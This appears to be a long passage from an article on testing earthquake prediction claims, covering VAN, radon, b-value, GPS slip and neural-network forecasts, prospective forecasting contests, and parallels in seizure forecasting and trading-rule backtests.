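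Mulargia and Gasperini also reported that the predictions matched earlier earthquakes better than later ones, as if the signals were after-effects. This claim is weak too, because only two of their 80 backward tests had p-values below 0.05, and 80 independent tests would produce about four by chance. Varotsos and colleagues attributed the better match with earlier earthquakes to aftershocks and to a misreading of some predictions.

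Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, ran a better test using the group's updated rules. He shuffled the dates of the earthquakes a million times and counted a prediction as successful only if its time, place and magnitude all matched an earthquake. The table shows his results for earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in the Greek catalogue.

| Method and catalogue | Earthquakes predicted | Expected by chance | p-value |
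|---|---|---|---|
| VAN, all earthquakes | 7 | 3.26 | 0.036 |
| VAN, one aftershock removed | 6 | 2.5 | 0.033 |
| VAN, one foreshock and three aftershocks removed | 3 | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| An alarm after every earthquake | 7 | 2.2 | 0.004 |

The seven earthquakes matched only five predictions, because some struck in clusters. The rule in the last row, like Luen and Stark's simple rule, relies only on clustering and needs no electrical measurements, although Kagan adjusted two of its settings to reach seven successes. In a second catalogue, compiled in the United States, the VAN predictions had p-values of about 0.10 to 0.12.

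The scoring rules were still unsettled in 1996. The group mentioned both 30 and 50 km as the maximum distance between an earthquake and its predicted location without choosing one, so Kagan used 100 km, as an earlier evaluation had. All seven successes were within 50 km of the predicted location, so a 50 km limit would have kept them all and reduced the number expected by chance. A 30 km limit would have left two successes.

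The proponents were therefore right about the 1992 test, which no method could have passed under many of its rules. But the corrected test gives VAN little support. Its p-value of 0.036 depends on rules that the group revised after the earthquakes and on a null without clustering, which is too easy to beat. Kagan did not rule out a real but weak connection.

### Radon, wells and a neural network in Italy

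After the earthquakes at L'Aquila in 2009 and in Emilia-Romagna in 2012, Italy's civil protection department funded nine groups to study possible precursors. It gave them until 31 May 2013 to report testable results, and three met the deadline. In *Purported precursors* (2015), Mulargia, Gasperini and colleagues tested two of the three methods on past earthquakes and the third on new ones.

The first method measured radon, a radioactive gas, in a well at Cazzaso in the northeast, with 17,783 measurements from 2002 to 2013. Its proponent defined an anomaly as a reading above 496 becquerels per cubic metre up to 2009, and above 148.7286 from 2010 on, without explaining the change. Mulargia and colleagues inferred that the proponent had chosen the new threshold afterwards to improve the match with earthquakes. They replaced both thresholds with a single one, two standard deviations above the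 average of the whole record.

The proponent had also not said how soon or how near an earthquake should follow, so Mulargia and colleagues tried 16 combinations, with alarms of 7 to 100 days and distances of 15 to 100 km. For each combination, they compared the radon alarms with simulated alarms of the same lengths at the same place but at random times. They used the real earthquakes throughout, which preserved their clustering.

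The best combination had a p-value of 0.08. Its seven alarms together covered 62% of the period and apparently caught 73% of the earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more within 30 km of the well. Sixteen independent tries would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 74% of the time. The tries overlapped, so the true figure is lower, but 0.08 would not have been significant even for a single try.

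The same comparison run backwards in time gave p-values that rounded to zero in six of the 16 combinations. Earthquakes crush rock, and the carbonate rocks common in the area release radon when crushed. Mulargia and colleagues concluded that the anomalies were probably effects of earthquakes. An effect of one earthquake can easily be mistaken for a precursor of the next when earthquakes occur in clusters.

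The second method used temperature, water flow, carbon dioxide and other readings from wells in Emilia-Romagna. After merging overlapping alarms, Mulargia and colleagues counted 73 predictions, 20 of them successful. Alarms at random times did at least as well in 80% of 10,000 simulations. The proponents had given no quantitative basis for their time and distance limits, but even with those limits the method did no better than chance.

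The third method was a neural network that a private company, Semeion, had trained on Italian earthquakes since 1981. It forecast the next day's largest magnitude in each of 2,054 small areas. Mulargia and colleagues scored its forecasts from July 2012 to March 2013, allowing errors of up to half a magnitude unit.

| Minimum magnitude | Earthquakes predicted | Predictions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
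| 2.0 | 1,385 of 1,908 | 1,513 of 2,202 |
| 3.0 | 38 of 176 | 29 of 128 |
| 3.5 | 5 of 57 | 5 of 47 |
| 4.0 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 6 |

The network scored well on small earthquakes. These often occur in bursts, so a simple rule based on the previous day's activity might have done as well, but nobody compared the two. The network failed completely on earthquakes large enough to matter to the public. Tuning in the evaluation did not cause that failure, because the network was forecasting new earthquakes.

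### A falling b-value

Another proposed precursor is a fall in b, the slope of the Gutenberg-Richter law. When b falls, larger earthquakes make up a greater share of the total. In laboratory experiments, b falls as the stress on a rock increases, so a low value might mark a fault close to breaking.

The usual estimate of b is

b = 0.434 / (average magnitude − minimum magnitude).

Because the formula uses an average, one large earthquake can change the result. Suppose a catalogue starts at magnitude 3 and b is 1, so the average magnitude is 3.434. Replacing one of 50 typical earthquakes with a magnitude 6.5 raises the average to about 3.496 and lowers the estimate of b to 0.88. With 2,000 earthquakes, the same replacement would barely change the estimate.

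Marzocchi, Spassiani and colleagues (2019), in *How to be fooled searching for significant variations of the b-value*, showed how this produces a false precursor. They simulated 10,000 years of earthquakes with an ETAS model in which b was always 1. The catalogue held 3.7 million earthquakes, including 1,140 of magnitude 6.5 or more. For each of these mainshocks that had at least 100 smaller earthquakes within 30 km in the preceding year, they estimated b from those smaller earthquakes.

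At the 5% level, b should have been significantly low in about 5% of cases, but the figure was 23%. Because of triggering, the periods before mainshocks contain disproportionately many strong foreshocks, and each one lowers the estimate of b.

The experiment used the same radius and period for every mainshock, so nothing was tuned. The error comes from looking only at periods that end in a mainshock while using a significance test that assumes those periods are typical.

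Missing data can also make b appear to fall, because the average magnitude rises when a network fails to record some of the smallest earthquakes. Marzocchi and colleagues divided simulated catalogues of 1,000 earthquakes into five parts and deleted small earthquakes from only one part. Each catalogue as a whole usually still looked complete, but b was significantly low in the altered part about 70% of the time. A strong foreshock also hides small earthquakes for a while, so the two errors can occur together.

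Marzocchi and colleagues recommend using at least a thousand earthquakes, or comparing the observed changes in b with those in a clustered model with constant b. They showed that the ordinary significance test cannot establish that b changes before earthquakes, but they did not rule out such changes.

A recent claim avoids part of the problem by naming a place in advance. *Advance identification of where the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake would begin* (2026) reports that, from 2019 until just before the magnitude 7.1 earthquake in southwest Japan, b was between 0.6 and 0.8 around the starting point, and that much of the largest slip crossed an area that earlier research had marked. A place marked in advance is better evidence than a low value found afterwards, but it gives no date. This is also one case, in a region that had a magnitude 7.3 earthquake in 2016, and its weight depends on how many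 other marked areas have not broken.

### Two hours of slip before large earthquakes

In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported that faults begin to slip slowly about two hours before large earthquakes. They expected this slip to move the ground far too little for a single GPS station to detect, so they combined 3,026 GPS records from before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more.

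They calculated how each station would move if the fault began to slip where the earthquake later started. Every five minutes, they compared this expected movement g with the measured movement u and added up the results:

S(t) = Σ u(t)·g / σ²,

where σ measures the noise at the station. The product u·g is positive when the station moves in the expected direction, and it counts for more when the expected movement is large. The sum S rose during the last two hours.

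Unlike the AMR researchers, Bletery and Nocquet used the same 48-hour window and 500 km radius for every earthquake, so they could not have produced the rise by choosing a favourable window for each one.

The main criticism was that instrument errors, such as errors in satellite orbits, can make all the stations in a region appear to move together. Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard removed this shared movement from the data and, according to Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*, found no sign of the two-hour slip.

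Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, confirmed this. For the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations, they averaged the movement of the stations more than 200 km away and subtracted it from every record, and the rise vanished. When they analysed this shared movement alone, a similar rise appeared.

They argued that the correction might also remove real slip. To check, they added an artificial slip signal to real noise from the previous day, and the correction erased it. But with other noise samples, the correction generally made the artificial signal easier to see, so this defence is weak.

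In their other tests, they measured how often noise alone would produce such a rise. They divided the final value of the smoothed sum by its highest value in the preceding 46 hours, which gave 1.82. The table shows how often the comparison data did at least as well as the real data.

| Comparison | Share at least as strong |
|---|---|
| Same stations at random times | 0.3% |
| Random times, also requiring an equally long steady rise | 0.03% |
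| Expected movements swapped among stations | 6.5% |
| The same swap, without the 2011 Tohoku earthquake | 8% |

The random times are good evidence that the rise is unusual, because those records contain shared noise too. But the figure of 0.03% is probably too low, since both measures describe a rise that the researchers had already seen. The swaps address the criticism more directly, because shared noise moves all stations alike, so it should matter little which expected movement goes with which station. The ratio was still typically 1.23 after a swap, and Bletery and Nocquet accepted that shared noise might account for a significant part of the signal. But the ratio was highest when they used the true locations of the earthquakes.

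Bletery and Nocquet had originally expected shared noise to cancel out over many earthquakes. But the 2010 Baja California earthquake supplied about a fifth of the total weight, and the weights are so uneven that the 90 earthquakes average out noise only about as well as a dozen equally weighted ones would. Removing the three most heavily weighted earthquakes made the rise much weaker. They also withdrew their earlier suggestion that an oscillation before the Tohoku earthquake might be a precursor.

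A study of the 2023 earthquake in southern Türkiye shows how far such checks can mislead. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, applied the same method to 24 stations and found a rise lasting several hours. Its ratio was 3.67, higher than for any of 192 randomly timed "fake earthquakes". The rise was strongest at the earthquake's true location and remained after they removed shared noise.

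The rise was still an error. The earthquake struck at 01:17 universal time, and the software had processed each day separately, which made some stations appear to jump at midnight. When Wang and colleagues processed the days together, the rise disappeared. They had also left out one of the two most affected stations when they analysed the fake earthquakes, so those results were not fully comparable with the results for the real one.

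This shows that a signal can pass tests of time and place and still come from the processing. It does not refute the worldwide result, since few large earthquakes strike just after midnight universal time. The evidence for a two-hour warning is therefore unsettled. Reanalysing the same earthquakes with different GPS software would help, as would testing the signal on new ones.

### Quiet periods in Japan and Chile

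*Pre-Seismic Quiescence Detected by K–R Critical Slowing-Down Indicators* (Pasupuleti, March 2026) reported the same warning pattern in Japan and Chile before earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more. The study measured how much the magnitudes of the last 50 earthquakes varied, and added a term for how strongly each magnitude was related to the next. At 14, 7, 3 and 1 days before the large earthquakes, this measure was 17–21% below normal in Japan and 18–22% below in Chile.

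Pasupuleti used identical settings for Japan and Chile, which left little room for tuning between the countries. He analysed 41 mainshocks in Japan and 58 in Chile, and corrected for testing 12 different days. The p-values for the four days ranged from 0.001 to 0.009.

However, the readings on the four days are not independent evidence. Before the Japanese mainshocks, 50 earthquakes took about six weeks to accumulate, so the readings 14 days and 1 day before a mainshock share about 70% of their earthquakes.

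The study's control also suggests that its test gives too many false positives. Pasupuleti simulated 20 ETAS catalogues without any precursor, placed fake mainshocks in them at random, and tested a single day. Seven of the 20 had a p-value below 0.05, where one would be expected. If the test worked properly, seven or more would occur only about once in 30,000 tries. One likely cause is that occasional large earthquakes raise the long-term average of the measure, so most ordinary days fall below it.

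Pasupuleti states that the false-positive rate drops to about 5% after the correction for 12 days, but gives no count of catalogues for that figure. The correction allows for the number of tests but assumes that each p-value is accurate, and the simulations suggest that these were not.

The choice of mainshocks is a larger problem. To avoid aftershocks, Pasupuleti used only mainshocks with no other earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in the previous 60 days. In Japan, the 50 earthquakes before such a mainshock usually fall within those 60 days, so none of them can reach magnitude 6. The comparison periods had no such restriction.

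Removing the largest earthquakes automatically makes magnitudes less variable. With a minimum magnitude of 4.5 and Japan's b-value of 1.2, excluding earthquakes of magnitude 6 and above lowers the variance by about 28%. The selection rule alone could therefore produce a drop of roughly the same size as the reported 17–21%, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the reported measure has a second term and a different scale.

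The rest of the results fit this explanation. At 21 days before the mainshock, when the 50 earthquakes begin to reach back beyond the 60 days, the drop was only 8% and not significant. Pasupuleti found no consistent drop when including every mainshock. With aftershocks removed, or the minimum magnitude raised to 5, it takes about four months to accumulate 50 earthquakes, and the drop was small and not significant in both cases. Pasupuleti attributed those two failures to low statistical power, although both analyses had more mainshocks than the original 41.

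The simulated catalogues could not reveal the problem because Pasupuleti placed the fake mainshocks at random, without applying the 60-day rule. A fair control would repeat the whole analysis using only those ETAS-generated large earthquakes that satisfy the rule.

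## What does testing on future earthquakes add?

A null catalogue can correct only for choices that the analyst repeats on it. Researchers do not always record those choices; the start dates in the 1998 AMR paper, for example, are unexplained. A prospective test does not require reconstructing the choices, because earthquakes that have not happened yet cannot have influenced them, even if the forecaster tried 10,000 windows on old earthquakes before choosing one.

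Announcing forecasts in advance also exposes selective reporting, provided that forecasters register all of them. If 20 teams each test a worthless method at the 5% level, at least one will probably pass. Readers who see only the successful paper may take it for a discovery, but with a register they could also see the other 19 attempts. Fixing the scoring rules beforehand also prevents disputes like the one over VAN, where people argued about whether a prediction had to be within 30 km or 120 km of the earthquake to count as a success.

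### What makes a forecast testable

Jackson (1996), in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, showed how much even a simple prediction has to specify. His example is a prediction of an earthquake of magnitude 6.0 or more during 1996, less than 20 km deep, in a box that contains California. He also named the catalogues that would supply the magnitude and location, the date on which to consult them, and the time zone. Catalogues often disagree about magnitude, so a forecaster who doesn't name one in advance can later pick one that makes the prediction a success.

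That prediction would be testable but nearly worthless. The box has about 1.5 such earthquakes a year, so someone with no forecasting skill who predicted at least one in a year would have a 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%, chance of being right.

Seismologists officially predicted, with 95% probability, that the next Parkfield earthquake would strike by 1993. With one earthquake there every 22 years on average, the chance of one in any ten years was 37%, so a success would have been slightly stronger evidence, though still not enough to reject luck as the explanation. No earthquake came until 2004. Jackson noted that nobody had rigorously defined the predicted event, and that most of the scientists involved adjusted the parameters instead of giving up the theory.

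Jackson recommended giving a probability for each region and period, because a bare prediction does not say how much confidence to lose when it fails. If pⱼ is the forecast probability for region j, and cⱼ is 1 if an earthquake occurs there and 0 if not, the forecast's log-likelihood is

L = Σ [cⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − cⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)].

The analyst calculates L for the forecast and for the null hypothesis, and the difference measures how much better one fits the earthquakes than the other. Suppose a forecast gives each of ten regions a 40% chance of an earthquake and the null hypothesis gives each 20%. If earthquakes strike five regions, the difference is 2.0, which means the outcome was about 7.6 times as probable under the forecast as under the null hypothesis. If they strike three, the difference is 0.07, which is too small to favour either.

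Jackson warned that earthquakes just outside a region create "a strong temptation to bend the boundaries". Spreading the probability smoothly over many small areas reduces that temptation, because a near miss gets partial credit. If the forecast must change as earthquakes occur, the forecaster should also write down the rules for updating it.

Testing alarms requires fuller records. In *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, Jackson (1996) asked for a quantitative definition of what triggers an alarm and of the earthquake it predicts. He also wanted evidence of every previous alarm and complete lists of the earthquakes the method had predicted and those it had missed. By this standard, he wrote, the VAN group had not yet stated a testable hypothesis.

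### Forecasting contests in California

The prospective experiment that began in California in 2006 followed many of these principles. The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) working group collected 19 five-year forecasts, 13 of them for mainshocks only. *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California* (Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer, 2017) describes the rules and the results.

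The group divided California and its surroundings into cells 0.1° (roughly 10 km) wide, and magnitudes into steps of 0.1 from 4.95 upward. Each team stated how many earthquakes it expected in each cell at each magnitude step. Modellers and testers agreed beforehand which catalogue to use and how to remove aftershocks. The main tests compared each forecast with the total number, locations and magnitudes of the earthquakes that occurred.

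RELM's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), set up testing centres around the world. These centres take earthquake data from an independent source and keep the original version, so later revisions to the catalogue cannot change a result unnoticed. CSEP also documents its software so others can repeat the tests.

Strader and colleagues later tested the RELM forecasts, unchanged, on the next five years of earthquakes, 2011–2015. Eleven of the twelve mainshock forecasts they evaluated predicted significantly too many earthquakes, including the one by Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson, which had done best in the original experiment. The table compares the Helmstetter forecast's results with those of two US Geological Survey forecasts.

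| Period | Mainshocks | Helmstetter and others | Geological Survey forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–2006 | 179 | Consistent | Too few predicted |
| 2006–2010 | 17 | Consistent | Consistent |
| 2011–2015 | 12 | Too many predicted | Consistent |

For the Helmstetter forecast, only the first row is retrospective. The forecast passed that test, but the test was a minimal check because its period includes the earthquakes used to build the forecast. The Survey completed its forecasts later, so only the last row is prospective for them.

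The Helmstetter forecast could have failed in 2011–2015 without being badly wrong. The 40-year record averages 22.4 mainshocks every five years, but only 12 occurred in that period. With 12 observed, the test rejects any forecast above about 21, so even a forecast of the long-term average would have failed, though it would have passed in 2006–2010. Strader and colleagues concluded that five years is too short to judge a forecast's long-term performance.

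One RELM forecast somewhat resembled a precursor method, because it predicted large earthquakes where the rate of seismic activity had fluctuated strongly. Its map failed the location test for 2006–2010, when 13 earthquakes struck the area it covered. It passed for 2011–2015, but only three earthquakes struck that area in those years, which made the test easy to pass.

### M8, in hindsight and in advance

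M8 is a Russian algorithm that declares five-year alarms for large circular areas, based mainly on changes in the number of earthquakes. Its results on past data looked excellent. Jackson cites 39 of 44 strong earthquakes falling within alarms that covered 20% of the space and time studied.

Healy, Kossobokov and Dewey (1992), in *A test to evaluate the earthquake prediction algorithm, M8*, warned that such studies are "notoriously subject to success-enhancement through hindsight" and designed a test on future earthquakes. They required a fully documented algorithm, a computer program that others could run, settings fixed in advance, and at least one null hypothesis stated before the test. Vladimir Kossobokov was one of M8's developers, so at least one of the method's proponents had accepted the test.

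*Testing an earthquake prediction algorithm* (Kossobokov, Healy and Dewey, 1997) reported the first results. The last row of the table comes from a later evaluation in *Earthquake prediction analysis* (Molchan and Romashkova, 2010), which covers only the world's largest earthquakes.

| Test of M8 | Earthquakes predicted | Probability of doing as well by chance |
|---|---|---|
| In hindsight, January 1985 to July 1991 | 8 of 10 | 2.9% |
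| In advance, July 1991 to July 1995 | 5 of 9 | 53% |
| In advance, magnitude 8.0 to 8.5, 1992 to 2009 | 10 of 18 | 3.7% |

With the same configuration, the algorithm's results went from significant to no better than chance. But nine earthquakes is a small sample, and a method with an 80% chance of catching each one would still catch five or fewer about 9% of the time.

The longer test is more favourable. The alarms covered about a third of the places and times where the largest earthquakes were expected, so luck would have produced about six successes, and M8 had ten. But the result is fragile. When Molchan and Romashkova allowed for uncertainty in the expected rates, the probability of doing this well by luck rose to 6.4%. They calculated that it would fall to 3.8% if M8 predicted the next earthquake and rise to 9.4% if M8 missed it.

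The result also depends on which earthquakes count. The original rules set a minimum magnitude of 8.0 but no maximum. After the 2004 Sumatra earthquake, analysts decided it was too large for this version of M8. With a limit of 8.7, which excludes Sumatra, the score is 11 of 21 and the probability is 4.7%. Counting Sumatra as a miss would raise the probability to 6.7%. There may be good physical reasons for a maximum, but the experimenters should have set one before the earthquake.

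A catalogue revision also removed one success, a 1995 earthquake near Iturup, by lowering its magnitude from 8.0 to 7.9. According to Helmstetter and Sornette, M8's official score by July 2002 was seven out of eight. Molchan and Romashkova's list gives six out of nine up to that date, and five out of twelve from then until the end of 2009.

The test is still running, with new alarms every six months, and M8's developers now report significance above 99%. Their comparison allows for where large earthquakes usually occur. But the null hypothesis assumes that earthquakes don't cluster in time, a problem Luen and Stark pointed out about an earlier evaluation. M8 responds to rising activity, so part of its success may come from ordinary triggering. A fair test would also compare it with a simple rule that declares an alarm after each earthquake. The alarms have little practical use so far, because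 each alarm circle is more than 1,300 km across.

Related algorithms have done well in Italy. *The contribution of pattern recognition of seismic and morphostructural data* (2014), which covers the early years of the experiment there, reports that one algorithm, CN, had predicted five of seven target earthquakes since July 2003 with alarms covering about 30% of the monitored space and time. A regional version of M8 had predicted five of nine with alarms covering 14%. The probability of such results by chance was below 3%. However, the calculation treats the targets as independent, and some struck in pairs within a single two-month window. If one pair supplied two of CN's five successes, counting it once would give four of six, and the probability of doing that well by chance would be 7%.

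### A forward test with loose rules

Reverse tracing of precursors (RTP) has more in common with AMR. Its developers look for chains of earthquakes that spread quickly over a wide area, which they interpret as a sign that distant faults are beginning to interact near a critical state. They then check the area for other changes, such as increased activity, and if they find enough, they declare an alarm, usually for nine months. RTP attracted worldwide attention in 2003, when they claimed two successful predictions.

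In *Risk and return*, Zechar and Zhuang (2010) scored all 29 alarms announced since then as bets. The team stakes one credit on each alarm. It loses the credit if no earthquake follows and wins (1 − p)/p credits if one does, where p is the probability of success by chance. These odds are fair, so an unskilled forecaster should break even on average.

Several bets had unclear outcomes, so Zechar and Zhuang calculated the score twice. A memo issued before the 2003 San Simeon earthquake in California gave no time limit and did not define the target, and a success there would have earned 43 credits. An alarm in Italy specified a minimum magnitude of 5.5, but one earthquake had a local magnitude of 5.7 and a moment magnitude of 5.2.

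| | Doubtful cases count for RTP | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms scored | 29 | 26 |
| Successes | 6 | 2 |
| Net credits | +84.4 | −4.15 |
| Simulated bettors who did better | Under 0.01% | About 94% |

So even though the alarms were issued before the earthquakes, the same results can still support either remarkable skill or none, depending on how they are scored. Even the strict score is lenient in one respect, because it leaves out seven target earthquakes that struck outside any alarm, including the one at L'Aquila. Zechar and Zhuang also could not tell whether the team had changed the algorithm's settings during the experiment, and they designed their own scoring method after it had begun.

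### How long the answer takes

The main drawback of a prospective test is the time it takes. California and Nevada had 42 mainshocks of magnitude 6 or more in 56 years, and at that rate ten more would take about 13 years. If a method's alarms cover 20% of the reference probability, each mainshock has a 20% chance of falling inside an alarm by luck. The probability of at least four successes in ten by luck is then 12%, and of at least five, 3.3%, so the method needs at least five to be significant at the 5% level.

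A useful method that truly catches half of all mainshocks would catch the five needed to pass only 62% of the time, so it would still have a 38% chance of failing the test after 13 years. The table extends the calculation to longer tests and to a weaker method.

| New mainshocks | Years | Successes needed | Chance of passing if the method catches 50% | Chance of passing if it catches 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
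| 10 | 13 | 5 | 62% | 25% |
| 20 | 27 | 8 | 87% | 40% |
| 30 | 40 | 11 | 95% | 49% |

A failed test can also be inconclusive. With ten mainshocks, two to four successes would be too few to reject luck as the explanation but too many to reject a true success rate of 50%. If someone had fixed a set of AMR alarms in 2008, when Hardebeck and colleagues published their study, they could have tested them on only about 13 mainshocks in California and Nevada by now, at the average rate.

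Researchers can shorten the wait by testing worldwide or by forecasting smaller earthquakes. A worldwide test, however, requires a method that works in very different regions. Including smaller earthquakes gave RELM 29 mainshocks in ten years, but only four reached magnitude 6, so Strader and colleagues could not judge how well the models forecast large ones.

### Replaying the past

A pseudo-prospective test gives a faster answer because the earthquakes have already happened. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* describes 288 monthly forecasts for the Sichuan–Yunnan region from 2000 to 2023. For each month, the researchers refitted two versions of ETAS to the earlier earthquakes and simulated 100,000 possible catalogues. One version had the same background rate everywhere, and the other let it vary from place to place.

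Each version's score was based on the probability it had given to the number of earthquakes that occurred in each area. A varying background clearly improved the forecasts when there were many earthquakes, for instance with a minimum magnitude of 3.0 or 3.5. With few earthquakes, chance fluctuations hid any difference, even after 24 years.

Knowledge of the past can leak into a test through its scoring, even when the models use only earlier data. After a great earthquake, the number of aftershocks in an area sometimes exceeded the number in any of the 100,000 simulations. The estimated probability was then zero and its logarithm minus infinity, so a single month could ruin a model's score. The researchers compared three remedies: extrapolating the probabilities with a power law, setting a minimum probability, and leaving such cases out. The ranking of the models depended on which remedy they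 used.

They had theoretical reasons for preferring the power law, but they chose it knowing that the magnitude 8.0 Wenchuan earthquake had struck the region in 2008. A forecaster in 2000 might not have thought about the problem. Hindsight can also influence the choice of region and minimum magnitude.

A complete catalogue can also give a retrospective test information that forecasters didn't have at the time. One of RTP's alarms in Japan used only earthquakes from before the magnitude 7.2 shock of August 2005, but the data arrived late, so the team declared the alarm after the shock. A replay with today's complete catalogue would count the alarm as a success worth 37 credits, although nobody could have acted on it. Since June 2024, the Chinese group has also issued forecasts for future periods, which avoid both problems.

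### Neural networks and the choice of baseline

Even a strict forward test provides little evidence of skill if the reference forecast is too easy to beat. In 1996, Jackson asked for null hypotheses that include clustering, but found none ready for general use. Jackson and Kagan (1999), in *Testable Earthquake Forecasts for 1999*, published a daily forecast that included clustering, partly as a standard that physical theories would have to beat. A new method therefore has to improve on a clustering model such as ETAS, not only on a Poisson forecast.

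Many machine-learning studies do not make that comparison. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 141 papers on earthquake forecasting and found that only 67% used any baseline, usually another machine-learning method or a simple Poisson model. They also describe a neural network with 13,000 parameters that forecast where aftershocks would occur. Mignan and Broccardo matched its results with a two-parameter model.

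*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) re-examined a neural network from an earlier version of the paper. The network forecasts weekly earthquake counts in large cells across the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia. Its advantage over a linear model largely disappeared once the linear model could have a different average rate in each cell. The remaining 3.4% gain was not significant and came from just one of 4,420 combinations of cell and week. Without it, the network was 0.7% worse than the linear model.

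The earlier version kept later data out of the training, but other decisions distorted its results. More than half of the earthquakes it used were below the magnitude at which the catalogue was complete. Alim also trained the network from only one random starting point. Five of the six effects in the original results table changed sign when re-examined.

A baseline such as ETAS can include clustering between forecast periods and still miss the clustering within them. Over 144 weeks, a version that treated the earthquakes within each week as independent predicted 0.72 cases of three or more earthquakes in one cell, but six occurred. Adding a parameter for extra variability raised the expected number to 4.45. A version that simulated the aftershocks triggered within the week also reproduced the busy weeks, but it predicted about a quarter too many earthquakes overall.

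Alim then froze the analysis, with every model fitted to data up to 2023, and downloaded the earthquakes from 2024 to September 2026. The Poisson forecasts failed again on the new data, and most of the models with extra variability passed. One of them failed because its forecasts became far too high outside the period used to fit it. Alim had also written down predictions of the outcome before the test, and reported the three that were wrong.

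## Does the same error occur in other kinds of forecasting?

The same error occurs wherever researchers choose what to measure after seeing the events. People who try to predict epileptic seizures, test trading rules on old prices or search for new particles have had to work out how strong a result their search would produce if there were no signal. As with earthquakes, that estimate is reliable only if the signal-free data used to make it behave like the real data in other respects.

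### Epileptic seizures

Around 2000, several groups reported that the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity made through electrodes, changes in a recognisable way before a seizure. The researchers could choose among many ways of measuring the signal, many electrodes and many lead times. Kreuz, Andrzejak and colleagues (2004) suggested in *Measure profile surrogates* that many of the claims might come simply from picking the best parameter, measure, channel or patient.

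The same group had already proposed a test in *Put Your Seizure Prediction Statistics to the Test* (Andrzejak, Kreuz and colleagues, 2003). They kept the EEG measurements and replaced the seizure times with random ones, called surrogates. Each surrogate sequence had as many seizures as the real one and the same distribution of gaps between them. The real seizure times gave a high score that might have passed for evidence of a warning sign, but it was well within the range of scores from 19 surrogate sequences.

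Kreuz and colleagues then kept the seizure times and randomised the measurements. They used a five-day recording from one patient, who had ten seizures, and two measures of how closely neighbouring parts of the brain were synchronised. For each measure they examined 18 pairs of electrode contacts and looked for either a rise or a fall in the four hours before a seizure, which made 36 options.

A measure that drifts slowly can stay low for hours, and a few of these low periods may precede seizures by chance. The surrogates therefore had to drift in the same way, just as a null catalogue has to contain bursts of earthquakes. Kreuz and colleagues rearranged the values in each record until their autocorrelation, the degree to which values a given time apart resemble each other, was nearly the same as in the original. They matched it over 26 hours, long enough to preserve a daily rhythm.

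One of the two measures, event synchronisation, scored higher than all 19 of its surrogates at five of the 18 pairs. If the pairs were independent, that would happen by chance about once in 650 tries. Kreuz and colleagues then took the best pair from the real recording, which was one of these five, and compared it with the best pair from each surrogate set. Three surrogate sets now scored higher, so the p-value rose to 0.2 and the pair no longer passed the test.

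The second measure, mean phase coherence, passed both tests. The first test was for changes at many places, and the other was for one strong change somewhere. Kreuz and colleagues warned that choosing between the tests gives the analyst another option. They also regarded a pass as necessary but not sufficient. The pass they reported came from a single patient.

Seizure researchers, like seismologists, have had trouble with null models that are too simple. *Seizure forecasting*, a 2023 review, gives the example of a device that issues warnings at random but always waits a minimum time between them. The device has no skill, but with enough data an analyst will correctly reject the hypothesis that its warnings follow a Poisson process, solely because of the minimum wait.

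Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009), in *Seizure prediction*, also pointed out a weakness in the seizure-time surrogates. A seizure changes the EEG for some time afterwards, which can affect later alarms. Randomising the seizure times breaks that connection, so the surrogate test assumes that seizures don't influence the alarms. If seizures come in clusters, an algorithm that only reacts to the last one could pass, much as Luen and Stark's rule of raising an alarm after every earthquake did. To fix this, Andrzejak and colleagues randomised the alarm times instead, while preserving any pattern in the alarms unrelated to prediction.

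The problem persists in seizure forecasting. The medical education site Omnicuris summarises a study that Andrzejak and co-workers published in March 2026, in which random forecasts of random seizure times caught 79% of the seizures with alarms covering 42% of the time. Alarms placed independently at random would catch about 42%. Random sequences also often contained cycles that were highly significant on a standard test. In surrogate tests, chance accounted for the whole performance.

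A study of seven patients with electrodes in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, shows how the choice of comparison can change a conclusion. The October 2025 version reported that seizure forecasts based on the phase of slow brain rhythms did better than chance, with an average score of 0.56 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.60) on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 2026 version, *Rhythms in longitudinal thalamic recordings are linked to seizure risk*, compared each patient's score with 200 surrogates, and none of the seven scores passed that test.

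Both statements could be true, because an average effect can be too weak to detect in any one patient. Forecasts that also used the strength of the rhythms passed in four patients. But forecasts based only on a diary of past seizures passed in five, so the electrode data did not clearly help.

### Trading rules

Investors backtest a trading rule by running it on past prices. They can tune the rule's settings, the assets and the period, and a computer can try thousands of combinations overnight. They usually score the rule by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability.

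Suppose none of the rules has a real advantage. Over five years of data, luck alone gives each rule an annual Sharpe ratio that varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The investor keeps only the rule with the highest ratio. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes how David Bailey and co-authors used the expected maximum of N random draws to set a minimum backtest length. The table applies that idea to independent rules.

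| Worthless rules tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio over five years | Years of data needed to bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 14.8 |

An investor who tests 100 worthless rules should expect the best one to have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.12. The same ratio would have a p-value of about 0.006 if the investor had picked the rule beforehand.

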